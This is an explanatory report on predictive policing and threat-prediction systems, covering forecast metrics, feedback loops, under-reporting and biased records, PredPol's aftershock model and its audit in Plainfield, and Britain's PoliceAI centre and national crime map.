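# Predicting threats from historical data: feedback loops, false alarms and the control of pre-emptive action

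## What threat-prediction systems do and who uses them

A threat-prediction system is software that uses past records to estimate where harm will occur, who will cause it or who will suffer it, so that someone can act first. Police forces use such systems to decide where to patrol and whom to visit, and border agencies use them to choose which travellers to question. Armies use them to propose targets, and companies that run AI chatbots use them to find users who may be planning an attack. In policing, the practice is called predictive policing, which *To police the future, from data to deployment* (Allen, 2026) defines as the use of statistical models on police and other data to forecast crime. A pre-emptive action is a patrol, visit, stop, arrest, referral or strike that follows from a prediction rather than from a completed offence or attack.

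### From records to action

An imaginary police force wants to reduce burglaries. Its *records* list every burglary that residents have reported over three years, with the address, date and rough time. Analysts divide the town into 1,200 squares, each 200 metres on a side, and count the reported burglaries in each square every week. They then fit a *model*, a mathematical rule that uses what the force knew at the start of a week (recent burglaries in the square, older ones, and burglaries in neighbouring squares) to estimate the number of burglaries in the square that week. Fitting means adjusting the weight of each input until the estimates for past weeks are close to the recorded numbers.

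On Monday morning the software applies the rule to the latest records and gives each square a *score*, here the estimated chance of at least one burglary in the next seven days. In an average week, 24 of the 1,200 squares, or 2 per cent, have a burglary. A square beside the railway station, with two break-ins in the past fortnight, scores 9 per cent. The force has enough officers to visit 20 squares an evening, and 20 squares score above 7 per cent, so it makes 7 per cent its *threshold*, the score above which it flags a square. The force chose that number to fit its staffing, not by a statistical rule, and would have set it lower with twice the officers.

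The station square now appears on a map with a *recommendation* that officers spend fifteen minutes there on foot between six and nine in the evening. A sergeant makes the *decision* to keep the station square and drop two others, where police will already be present for a football match. The *action* comes at seven, when two officers walk the street, talk to a shopkeeper, and stop and search a young man with a rucksack. They find a little cannabis but no burglary tools.

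By midnight the force has recorded one search, one cannabis offence and no burglaries in the station square. The patrol may have deterred a burglar, but it is much more likely that none was coming, since the forecast chance of a burglary was only 9 per cent for the whole week. The cannabis offence is a discovered incident, recorded because an officer was there to observe it. The forecast was based on reported incidents, which were burglaries that victims or witnesses told the police about. The cannabis offence won't affect next week's map if the model counts only burglary reports, but if it counts all offences, the station square will score higher because officers went there this week. That would be a feedback loop, in which predictions direct action, the action changes the records, and the records shape the next predictions.

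### Places, people and whole populations

The burglary map is a *place-based forecast*, a prediction that crime is likely in a given area during a given period. It does not identify individuals, and police usually respond by sending officers or equipment. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, has shared maps with police forces that mark the worst areas for knife crime down to a tenth of a square kilometre. In *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations* (2026), the government announced over £26 million to act on these maps. The money pays for patrols, cameras, live facial recognition and knife arches, which are walk-through metal detectors.

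A *person-based score* is a number expressing a named individual's estimated risk of offending or being harmed. It can lead to a home visit, closer supervision or a referral to social services. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, gives two examples in *England and Wales* (2026). West Yorkshire Police use Corvus IOM Case to score how likely an individual is to reoffend, and Lincolnshire Police use CESIUM to flag children at risk of exploitation. The first tool is used to identify possible threats and the second possible victims, but the same child can be both. Tracey Burley, who runs the charity St Giles, made that point about knife crime in her comments on the government's plans in *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* (2025).

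*Population screening* checks everyone in a large group, such as all air passengers, for patterns thought to signal a threat, without starting from a suspect or a location. The operator then stops or questions those who match. US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and prompt local police to pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime, according to a finding by the outlet 404 Media that Cushing and Masnick relay in *predictive policing* (2026), a running collection of posts on the news site Techdirt. Military target selection can combine screening with individual scores, and the resulting action may be a strike.

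In practice, place-based and person-based prediction overlap. The British government wants a national crime map that predicts places, but the data it proposes to use include criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders, so a street could score highly because of who lives there.

### How to measure a forecast

Suppose a police force scores 1,000 people, 50 of whom will commit an offence in the coming year. It flags the 100 with the highest scores, and 25 of them commit an offence that year.

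| | Will offend | Will not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 875 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the population for whom the predicted event occurs (50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent). *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real (25 in 100, or 25 per cent). *Recall* is the share of real cases that are flagged (25 in 50, or 50 per cent). The 75 people whom the force flagged wrongly are *false positives*, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that are wrongly flagged (75 in 950, or about 7.9 per cent).

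The 7.9 per cent is the 75 wrongly flagged people divided by everyone harmless. Dividing the same 75 by everyone flagged shows that 75 per cent of the flags were wrong. The two figures are easy to confuse, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the lower one while a critic truthfully complained of the higher. Overall accuracy does not help settle the matter, because the force classified 900 of the 1,000 people correctly, or 90 per cent, but would have reached 95 per cent by flagging nobody.

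Still, the scores carry information, since a flagged person is five times as likely to offend as someone drawn at random from the thousand. Whether that is good enough depends on what the force does to the 75 flagged people who do not offend, because an arrest does them a great deal of harm and an unneeded offer of mentoring does little.

The force can also move the threshold. If it flagged 200 people, it might catch 35 of the 50 future offenders. Recall would rise to 70 per cent, precision would drop to 17.5 per cent, and the false positive rate would more than double, to about 17.4 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the theorem that relates these measures, precision also falls as the base rate falls if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

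### From crime maps to forecasts

Police commanders tracked crime with pins on wall maps long before they had computers. In 1994 the New York Police Department, under William Bratton, began regular meetings, known as CompStat, at which senior officers answered for the latest crime figures and maps of where crimes had occurred. *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, traces the spread of the term "predictive policing" to Bratton's work with federal officials in the late 2000s, when he ran the Los Angeles police. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, paid seven agencies to develop predictive models in 2009 and backed projects in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2011. PredPol, a Californian company founded in 2012, sold police departments daily predictive maps based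 on a formula from the study of earthquake aftershocks. Chicago's police scored individuals on their risk of involvement in a shooting.

Around 2020, several of the best-known users stopped using these systems. Chicago's police stopped using their scores in late 2019. The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing the pandemic's strain on their budget, and two months later Santa Cruz, one of the company's first customers, banned predictive policing. Funding has since returned, for example in Britain. In August 2025 the government asked universities and companies to build an interactive crime map of England and Wales by 2030, with £4 million in initial funding and prototypes due by April 2026. The state research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), describes the aim in *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?* as detecting, tracking and predicting concentrations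 of knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft and anti-social behaviour. By April 2026 the funder had launched five research challenges on safer streets, including work on where crime concentrates, according to Science and Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026).

### The case for prediction

Supporters of these systems point out that crime is concentrated. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, a small number of places and a small share of people account for much of it, so past data can help police anticipate where harm is most likely. The institute treats careful place-based forecasting as an extension of hot spots policing, which concentrates patrols in high-crime places and has some of the strongest evidence in criminology behind it. It finds the results of other applications more mixed.

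How strongly crime clusters depends on the scale of the map. The British government directs its knife-crime money to 27 police forces whose areas account for 90 per cent of the offences, but England and Wales have only 43 forces, so this is weak evidence of clustering. The Home Office's *Protecting lives, building hope* (2026) gives a stronger figure, with London, the West Midlands and Greater Manchester recording 43 per cent of knife-enabled crime but having roughly a quarter of the population. The plan also says that knife crime clusters in small areas over multiple years. This is its most important claim for forecasting, because clusters that moved every month would be no use for prediction. But if clusters stay in place for years, last year's map might find them just as well as predictive software.

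The second argument is that police have too few officers to be everywhere, so they must choose where to patrol. Without forecasting software, they rely on habit, the loudest complaints or a sergeant's hunch. These are also predictions, but nobody records or checks them. Much of the software's early appeal lay in the hope that it would allocate patrols more objectively. This seems the best argument for prediction because it compares the software with what police would otherwise do, but it needs evidence that the software does better.

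Officials might have stopped some past attacks. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the CIA had known for well over a year that one future hijacker held a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but that neither man was put on the government's watchlist until late August 2001. In Britain, the teenager who murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024 had been referred three times to Prevent, the government's counter-radicalisation programme, and officers had closed the case each time. These cases are strong evidence for linking records but weaker evidence for scoring people, because in both cases officials already had the names and did too little with them. Looking back only at attacks also leaves out the people who showed similar signs and never hurt anyone, and a system has to be judged on them as well.

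### PoliceAI

Britain's largest current commitment to AI in policing is PoliceAI, a national centre launched on 10 June 2026. The government had announced it in January in a police reform plan, the Home Office's *From local to national* (2026). The College of Policing, the professional body for England and Wales, hosts the centre until a planned National Police Service can take it over. The centre has a laboratory to build and test tools, a team to help forces adopt them, and a coordinating arm that is to publish a register of the AI in use. Chief officers, not the centre, remain responsible for operational decisions and for judging whether using a given tool is ethical.

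Accounts of the AI centre's budget differ. The January plan set aside £115 million over three years for AI and automation across policing, and Science and Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026) allocated the whole sum to the centre. The government's launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* (2026), put the centre's own funding at £75 million over three years. Sarah Jones called that a minimum in *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI* (2026). The £115 million also covers other work, including software that redacts video, the handling of non-emergency calls and 40 more facial recognition units. A separate £26 million for a national facial recognition system brings the package to £141 million.

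Little of this is for forecasting crime. *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (Home Office, 2026) lists the centre's first-year priorities, which are mostly paperwork and evidence tasks: assembling case files, preparing disclosure to the defence, searching CCTV footage and classifying images. The Home Office expects the time saved to reach 6 million hours a year, equivalent to 3,000 full-time officers. Hoskins and van Ark (2026), of the University of Manchester, call those hours unmapped and unproven, and warn that technology raises productivity only where it relieves the right bottleneck.

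Forecasting tools are nevertheless in use, because individual forces bought them before the centre existed. A study led by Northumbria University (2026) counted 70 AI tools in use, on trial or under development in the criminal justice system of England and Wales, including systems that predict burglaries. According to Statewatch, at least 27 of the 70 were in active use. Andy Marsh, the head of the College of Policing, gave a higher figure in an interview that appears in Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*. He said the college was examining around 100 deployed tools, some of them for predictive policing.

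The centre's main promise, to cut paperwork, could make those tools less reliable. In *Police.AI* (2026), a commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, Elijah Glantz and Pia Hüsch welcome the centre but point out that police data depend on officers entering them. If forces cut paperwork by recording less information, or recording it badly, predictive models will pick up false patterns and officers will act on them.

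## What historical records capture and what they miss

A police database holds the offences that police know about, and that number depends on what residents report and how officers record it, as well as on what offenders do. If recorded burglary in a district doubles, burglars may have been busier, the force may have opened an online reporting form, or a new supervisor may have stopped officers from filing break-ins as vandalism. A forecasting model that uses only these records can't distinguish between the three causes, so it treats each as a rise in burglary.

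### From an offence to a database entry

An offence can drop out at several points before it is recorded. First, somebody has to notice it. A householder will usually spot a break-in, but a passenger whose phone is stolen on a bus may assume she dropped it. The buyer and seller in a drug sale both know about it, but both want to keep it quiet.

The victim or a witness then has to tell the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), the US Justice Department's report on its annual survey of victims, lists common reasons for not reporting: fear of reprisal, reluctance to get the offender into trouble, doubt that the police would help, and a belief that the matter was private or trivial. Older victims, women, and people who were injured or faced a weapon are more likely to report, according to studies reviewed in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive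 policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). Trust in the police also affects reporting. In Milwaukee, residents made far fewer reports after the public learned of police violence against an unarmed black man, and the fall was steepest in black neighbourhoods.

In US surveys, white victims leave more crime unreported than black or Hispanic victims do, as Jeffrey Brantingham notes in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018). Brantingham is an anthropologist who co-founded PredPol, so he has an interest in the matter, but Akpinar and colleagues cite similar findings for assault.

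Victims and witnesses supply about 80 per cent of crime reports and officers at the scene about 6 per cent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). But officers can decline to record a complaint. In Kensington, for example, police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents. People in racially mixed communities there were less willing to complain.

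Whoever records an offence must choose a category for it, and a forecast for one type of crime misses every case filed under another. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) reports that the Los Angeles police misrecorded 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The error came to light only in 2015, when the department was already working with PredPol, though nobody has established whether the company's software used those records. Correct entries also go out of date, which is most dangerous in an army's list of targets.

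Burglary data consist mostly of reported incidents, and drug data mostly of discovered ones. The number of reported incidents depends on how willing residents are to call. The number of discovered incidents depends on where officers spend their time, hence the risk of a feedback loop. For any district, then:

recorded offences = (offences × share reported × share of reports recorded) + other offences that officers discover

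Under-reporting distorts a crime map mainly when it differs from place to place. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a year, and police learn of them only from victims. In the northern district, victims report 60 per cent of burglaries and police record 90 per cent of the reports, which makes 54 entries. In the southern district, victims report 30 per cent and police record 80 per cent of the reports, which makes 24. A model using these records will rate the north as more than twice as dangerous. If both districts had the south's rates, the database would miss 76 burglaries in each, but the model would rate them as equally dangerous.

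### What victims tell the police

Victim surveys estimate the missing offences by asking people directly. Tapp and Coen give the share of each type of crime in the United States that reached the police:

| Offence | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72.4% | 75.0% |
| Robbery | 42.4% | 73.4% |
| Aggravated assault | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| Burglary | 42.2% | 40.7% |
| Simple assault | 40.9% | 40.4% |
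| Other theft | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46.0% | 23.6% |

In 2024 the figure was 48 per cent for all violent crime and 30 per cent for property crime. The large changes for robbery and sexual assault may not be reliable, even though both are statistically significant. The 2024 figures come from about 109,000 people instead of the usual 240,000, because the survey's managers were testing a new questionnaire on the other half of the sample. The property figures barely changed and are safer to use.

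That new questionnaire recorded much more crime than the old one for the same year. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives a 2024 rate of 104.6 "other thefts" per 1,000 households, compared with 79.3 under the old questions. If the extra thefts were mostly minor ones that people had not bothered to report, the true share reported to the police is below 25 per cent.

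The crime analyst Jeff Asher points out in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (2026) that police records and the survey usually agree about the direction of national crime. In 2025 property crime fell by 19 per cent in the survey and by an estimated 12.4 per cent in the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), which draws on police agencies covering 96 per cent of the population. A patrol forecast, however, compares neighbourhoods within a city, and a national survey cannot show how reporting varies between them.

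### The Bogotá simulation

Bogotá is one of the few cities with figures on both how many residents are victims of crime and how many of those victims go to the police. Its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents across 19 districts. In the first half of 2014, the share who had been victims of a crime ranged from 5 to 18 per cent by district, and the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13 to 33 per cent. Akpinar and colleagues used these figures to test a forecast that relies only on victims' reports and excludes arrests and drug offences.

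The team generated six years of artificial crimes with a formula like PredPol's, in which each crime briefly raises the chance of another nearby. They removed some so that each district matched its victimisation rate in surveys, and treated the rest as the true crimes. To simulate reported crimes, they then deleted true crimes at random until only the share that victims report in each district was left. They fitted one model to about four years of the true crimes and another to the reported crimes from the same length of time. Every day for 189 days, they used each model to pick the 50 squares with the highest predicted crime on a one-kilometre grid, about 5.7 per cent of the city. They ran the simulation 50 times.

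The model with the full data put roughly the right number of hotspots in every district, but the model with only reported crimes did not. Usaquén has the city's highest victimisation rate and its lowest reporting rate, and the second model gave it only 20.4 per cent of the hotspots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims report, received 126.1 per cent of the right number. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it. A much simpler model, which averages each square's recent crime counts, produced similar errors, so the errors came from the data and not from the aftershock formula.

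To correct for underreporting, Akpinar and colleagues divided each district's forecast by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hotspots per district close to the true number, but the model often picked the wrong squares because a single correction for a whole district doesn't account for differences in reporting between its streets. A more accurate correction would require a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares an area's reporting pattern with those of areas that have similar crime records. This method can flag odd patterns for investigation, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing.

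The errors in Bogotá affected districts across income levels. Usaquén is one of the city's wealthiest districts, while those with too many predicted hotspots were middle-class and working-class. Akpinar and colleagues suspect that Usaquén's reporting rate is low partly because it has more burglary and theft, which victims see as less serious. If so, a model for burglary alone might show smaller gaps than this one, which combined all crimes. The simulation also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime or reporting, and the survey classifies victims by where they live, which may not be where the crime happened. The simulation is still good evidence that uneven reporting can misdirect patrols even without police bias, but the size of the error will differ from city to city.

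### How much misclassification a model can absorb

Brantingham asked how much officers would have to distort crime records to change a forecast. He reasoned that an officer who is prejudiced against a victim may downgrade a burglary to vandalism, which makes the area look safer and reduces patrols. Prejudice against a suspect may have the opposite effect, by leading the officer to upgrade a trespass to a burglary. Since police learn of most crimes from victims, he expects downgrading to be more common, which would leave minority neighbourhoods with too little policing for serious crime.

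To test the size of the effect, Brantingham simulated a history of 620 crimes and fitted PredPol's type of model to it. He then removed between 2 and 20 per cent of the crimes at random, to imitate downgrading, and refitted the model. The estimated background rate of crime fell steadily but stayed within the range that chance alone produces unless about a fifth of the crimes were missing. Adding crimes, to imitate upgrading, had a stronger effect, and he sees cause for concern once the additions exceed 5 per cent.

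So a few misfiled burglaries probably won't change a crime map much. A place that tops the list every week will stay on it, as Brantingham says, but one near the cut-off could drop off after a small distortion. His comparison with chance favours the model, though, because random error pushes an estimate up one month and down the next, while biased recording pushes it the same way every month. He also spread the errors evenly, and he concedes that the results might be quite different if officers misrecorded clusters of crimes. In Bogotá, the missing share was at least two thirds in every district, but it was the differences between districts that distorted the predictions.

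### Arrests, poverty and race

Burglary reports seldom name the burglar, so police forces that want to score individuals for risk usually use arrests. An arrest is a weak measure of offending because it happens only if the police learn of an offence, settle on a suspect and decide to detain that person, who may be innocent. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom use illegal drugs. If police patrol one heavily, they might arrest 30 drug users there and 10 in the other. A model fitted to these arrests would rate residents of the first neighbourhood as three times as risky.

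Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* compares a map of estimated drug use in Oakland, California, based partly on a national health survey, with a map of police drug records. Estimated use is spread across the city, while the police records cluster in poorer and largely nonwhite areas. Some of the gap could reflect open street dealing, which police and neighbours notice more than use at home, but a model fitted to the records would not separate that part of the gap from the rest.

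Deleting race from the data does not solve the problem. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, call this remedy "unawareness" and explain that a model can still treat groups differently through features that correlate with race. Housing, school and welfare records are examples. A family in public housing that falls behind on rent, claims benefits and has a child excluded from school will appear in three official databases. A richer family with the same troubles may borrow from relatives and hire a tutor, and appear in none. If the model counts such entries as signs of risk, it will score the poorer family higher partly because officials know more about that family. Where minorities are poorer on average, the scores will also differ by race. Bristol has combined records like these in a database of families.

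The choice of what to predict can have the same effect. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of an employer who defines a good worker as one who is rarely late. Poorer people live further from the city centre and face more delays, so this definition puts them at a disadvantage however well they work. It does the same to immigrants if they are poorer on average.

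Analysts can also remove the correlated columns, but they may lose real information. Hardship can put a child in danger, and a council that ignored it might miss children who need help. That is a good reason to use such data to offer support, but a much weaker reason to use them to choose whom to search.

### Records of unlawful policing

Richardson and colleagues examined the use of records produced by unlawful policing. They extend the term "dirty data", which usually means missing or wrong entries, to cover records from corrupt, biased or illegal practices, including planted evidence and manipulated crime statistics. They looked at 13 US jurisdictions where official findings of such misconduct overlapped in time with the development or use of predictive systems. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct were available to the system. In the other four, the evidence was inconclusive.

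Richardson and colleagues' strongest case is Chicago. Police there scored people largely on arrest records at a time when, according to a civil liberties group's review, officers were making many unlawful stops, disproportionately of black residents. In New Orleans, the Justice Department reported in 2011 that police had a pattern of unlawful stops, searches and arrests. The next year the city began using Palantir software that drew on police reports and on the cards officers fill in after stopping someone. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned the data first. In Maricopa County, Arizona, a federal court found that the sheriff's office had unconstitutionally stopped and detained Latino drivers, and the Justice Department warned that distrust was making victims and witnesses less willing to come forward. Abusive policing can therefore increase the number of incidents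 police discover in a neighbourhood while reducing the number people report.

An overlap in dates means that bad records could have shaped the forecasts, but it does not prove that they did. Richardson and colleagues could not rerun any system without the suspect data, and they say they often could not trace a direct link because of secrecy. The study is best read as a strong reason to make police forces and vendors disclose what goes into their models.

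### The case for using the records anyway

Vendors reply that critics have picked the worst data. PredPol said it left out drug offences, traffic citations and arrests, and the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, said they relied on victims' reports. This answers part of the criticism well, because sending a patrol to a street does not create a burglary victim there. The answer is strongest for vehicle theft, three quarters of which is reported to the police. Only about 41 per cent of burglaries are reported, but burglary is still far better measured than drug crime, which seldom has a victim to report it. Richardson and colleagues object that officers still decide what to record as a crime, and that callers have their own prejudices.

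The defence also applies only to maps. The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* argues that critics should not group place-based tools with lists of people such as Chicago's. That seems right, but it makes the lists harder to defend, because a police force can map burglaries without arrest data but would struggle to score known offenders without it.

Police who stop using predictive software will still be using the same records. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated patrols in Baltimore and found that ordinary hot spots policing had similar bias problems. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was on average both fairer and more accurate, although its bias grew faster. In some simulations the bias was towards over-policing white neighbourhoods, so a force can't assume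 that its records are biased in the same direction as Oakland's.

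## Forecasting where crime will happen

The simplest crime forecast is a map of past crimes. An analyst who expects next month's burglaries to happen where last year's did can count the burglaries in each square of a grid and send patrols to the squares with the highest counts. More elaborate methods are worth using only if they forecast better than this map.

### Hotspot maps

Counting crimes by square can hide a cluster. If four burglaries happen around a crossroads where four squares meet, each square may contain only one. *Kernel density estimation* avoids this problem because it does not use squares. The software places a small, smooth hill over each past crime, then adds up the heights of all the hills at every point on the map. Where crimes are close together, the hills overlap and the total is high. The analyst chooses how wide to make the hills. Very narrow hills produce a spike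 at each burgled address, while very wide ones turn a whole district into a single mound.

The basic method ignores dates, so a burglary from last January counts as much as one from yesterday. Later versions give recent crimes more weight, and their developers reported better accuracy, according to Semsar and colleagues. Risk terrain modelling, from Rutgers University, also factors in how people use the land. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) describes how the method showed that many serious assaults in Newark, New Jersey, were happening in vacant lots, and how a housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on.

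Even a simple count of crimes requires choosing a cell size and how many months of records to use. In *What are we measuring?*, Davies, Birks and Smith tested both choices on three years of violent and sexual offences in West Yorkshire. With smaller cells and shorter periods, crime looked more concentrated, but the hotspots moved more from one period to the next. The right choice depends on the planned response. Patrols can follow a hotspot that moves every month, but a council redesigning a junction needs one that will last at least until the work is finished.

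### PredPol's aftershock model

Burglaries also cluster in time, perhaps because a burglar who has found an easy street comes back within days. Earthquakes behave similarly, since each one raises the chance of further tremors nearby. PredPol's model borrows the seismologists' formula. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give this version for a single cell of the map:

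rate = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω·days since each past incident)

- The *rate* is the number of crimes the model expects per day in that cell, at that moment.
- μ (mu) is the background rate, which applies even if nothing has happened there lately. Each cell has its own.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up", with one term for every past incident in the cell.
- θ (theta) is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off.
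- ω (omega) sets how fast the effect fades. The average delay before an aftershock is 1/ω days.
- exp(−ω·days) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −ω·days. It equals 1 at the moment of the crime and shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a cell has a background rate of μ = 0.1 burglaries a day, with θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.2. It had one burglary yesterday and another five days ago. Yesterday's adds 0.3 × 0.2 × exp(−0.2), or about 0.049, to the rate. The earlier one adds 0.3 × 0.2 × exp(−1), or about 0.022. The rate is therefore about 0.171 a day, 71 per cent above the background. If there are no more burglaries for nineteen days, these two will be 20 and 24 days old and will together add less than 0.002, so the rate will have fallen to about 0.102.

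Nobody can observe whether a given burglary was an aftershock, so the software estimates μ, θ and ω using expectation-maximisation. It first guesses the three numbers and uses them to calculate the probability that each recorded crime was background or an aftershock of a particular earlier crime. A new burglary in the example cell would have a 58 per cent probability of being background, 29 per cent of being an aftershock of yesterday's burglary and 13 per cent of being an aftershock of the earlier one. The software then recalculates the three numbers from these probabilities (θ, for instance, becomes the sum of the aftershock probabilities divided by the number of crimes) and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

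The software ranks the cells by rate and marks the top ones for patrol as boxes about 500 feet (150 metres) on a side, roughly a city block. Whether a cell is marked depends only on its rank, so the example cell at 0.171 would still rank below a cell with a background rate of 0.2 and no burglary for a month. When background rates differ widely, the same places will top the list on most days, and the result will look much like an ordinary hotspot map.

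The formula uses only the times and places of past incidents and no information about residents. Ensign and colleagues stress that it therefore predicts recorded incidents rather than crime, and the gap between the two can widen once patrols add their own records.

### How to score a map

An obvious measure of a forecast is its *hit rate*, the share of crimes that fall inside the flagged boxes. This is recall applied to places. It means little by itself, because a map that flagged the whole town would score 100 per cent.

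In the imaginary town of 1,200 squares, police flag 20 squares a week. Over ten weeks the town has 240 burglaries, 18 of them in squares flagged for that week, a hit rate of 7.5 per cent. The flagged squares cover 1.67 per cent of the town, so they contain 4.5 times as many burglaries as squares chosen at random would. Analysts call this ratio the *predictive accuracy index*. Precision is 9 per cent, since police flagged 200 squares over the ten weeks and 18 of those had burglaries.

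An index of 4.5 is less impressive if the simple map scores almost as well. If the 20 squares with the most burglaries last year would have included 16 of the 240, the simple map's index is 4, and the software has correctly predicted two more burglaries than the map in ten weeks.

Figures on the concentration of crime can also mislead. In Seattle, half of all reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5 per cent of the blocks, according to a study cited in The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). Choosing those blocks would give an index of 11, but a forecaster has to choose before the crimes happen and will usually do worse.

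### PredPol's predictions in 38 places

Independent researchers had little chance to check PredPol's real forecasts until journalists followed a link on the Los Angeles police website to an unsecured server holding millions of them. Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino Neighborhoods* (2021), a joint investigation with The Markup, analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties. The reporters compared them with census data for block groups, areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people.

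In 32 of the 38 places, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted block groups than of the whole jurisdiction. The same was true of low-income households in 27 places and of white residents in only eight. PredPol's software made 12,187 predictions in under two years for one block group of 1,810 residents in Jacksonville, Texas. PredPol said the software had repeated its predictions because Jacksonville had set up too many daily shifts.

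The company's main defence was that its software uses no data on race. But its founders knew that patrols could still be uneven. In 2018 a team led by one of them found that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The team also found a way to narrow the gap, though it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. PredPol's chief executive told the reporters that the company did not adopt the change because it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

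This argument is serious because, if burglary victims live mostly in poor districts, spreading patrols evenly would give them less protection for each crime they suffer. But it holds only if the forecasts are accurate and the patrols prevent crime, and the 2021 investigation could not properly test either. In the 11 departments that released arrest records, it found that arrest rates in the boxes were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. Officers may often have ignored the predictions, but almost no department would say which boxes they had visited.

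### Plainfield, New Jersey

Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people, was the exception. Its police paid $20,500 for a year of PredPol and $15,500 for a second, but told the reporters that they never used it to direct patrols. This made the city a good place to test the forecasts. Where officers do respond, a predicted box with no crime may mean that the forecast was wrong or that the patrol scared the burglar off. This ambiguity also complicates field trials.

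The Markup compared the predictions from 25 February to 18 December 2018 with the city's crime reports. A prediction counted as correct if the predicted type of crime happened in the box during the shift, which lasted over 11 hours. The reporters enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, and excluded the 129 predictions where an officer had happened to visit. Fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 predictions, or under 0.5 per cent, matched a reported crime.

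| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary | All predicted types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions issued | 5,766 | 10,141 | 23,760 |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 | 336 |
| Crimes that matched a prediction | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) | 34 (10%) |
| Unpatrolled predictions that matched a crime | 0.6% | 0.1% | under 0.5% |

The low success rate is weaker evidence against the software than it looks, because the software issued 80 predictions a day for a city that averaged about one crime of the predicted types a day. Even if each of the 336 crimes had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4 per cent.

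The Markup concluded that the forecasts were slightly better than picking locations at random. That seems about right for burglary but looks too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so by a rough calculation, randomly placed boxes would have matched about 2 per cent of the robberies and assaults and 3 per cent of the burglaries. The software's predictions matched 14 per cent of the robberies and assaults and 7 per cent of the burglaries. These percentages represent small numbers of crimes, and chance is a weak baseline anyway. A map of the previous year's robberies would be a better one, but the analysis did not include it.

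Unreported crime does not explain the software's low success rate either. If half the crimes in Plainfield went unreported, and the predictions matched those as often as they matched reported crimes, the success rate would double but still be under 1 per cent.

So the model may have learned something about where crime happens despite the low match rate, but its boxes were of little use to a patrol officer, who could have visited 200 and expected to find at most one of the predicted crimes. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, told The Markup that the product was supposed to put officers in the right place at the right time, and that a window as long as a shift defeats the purpose. Wrong predictions can also harm residents, because police who go somewhere for no good reason may still stop people there.

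PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, did not answer the reporters' questions about Plainfield. Its website carried praise from a Plainfield sergeant, who cited a robbery ten feet from a box, but with 80 boxes a day some crimes were bound to happen near one. The company had earlier warned police in Elgin, Illinois, whose officers felt they could make similar predictions from experience, that the software might not work especially well in places with little crime. That may well explain Plainfield's results, but the company sold the software there anyway. In 2023 the magazine Wired reported that Geolitica would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, which hired its engineers, said it had not bought the prediction code.

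### Britain's national crime map

The British government's planned crime map builds on the knife-crime map that the Home Office already shares with police forces. The existing map divides England and Wales into nearly 1.5 million hexagons and gives the number of knife crimes in each. It shows hotspots but does not forecast. In Brixton, south London, it showed two hexagons with a lot of knife crime. Police and the council traced much of the problem to phone robberies, found where people were hiding knives, and responded with patrols, youth workers, better cameras and changes to the sites.

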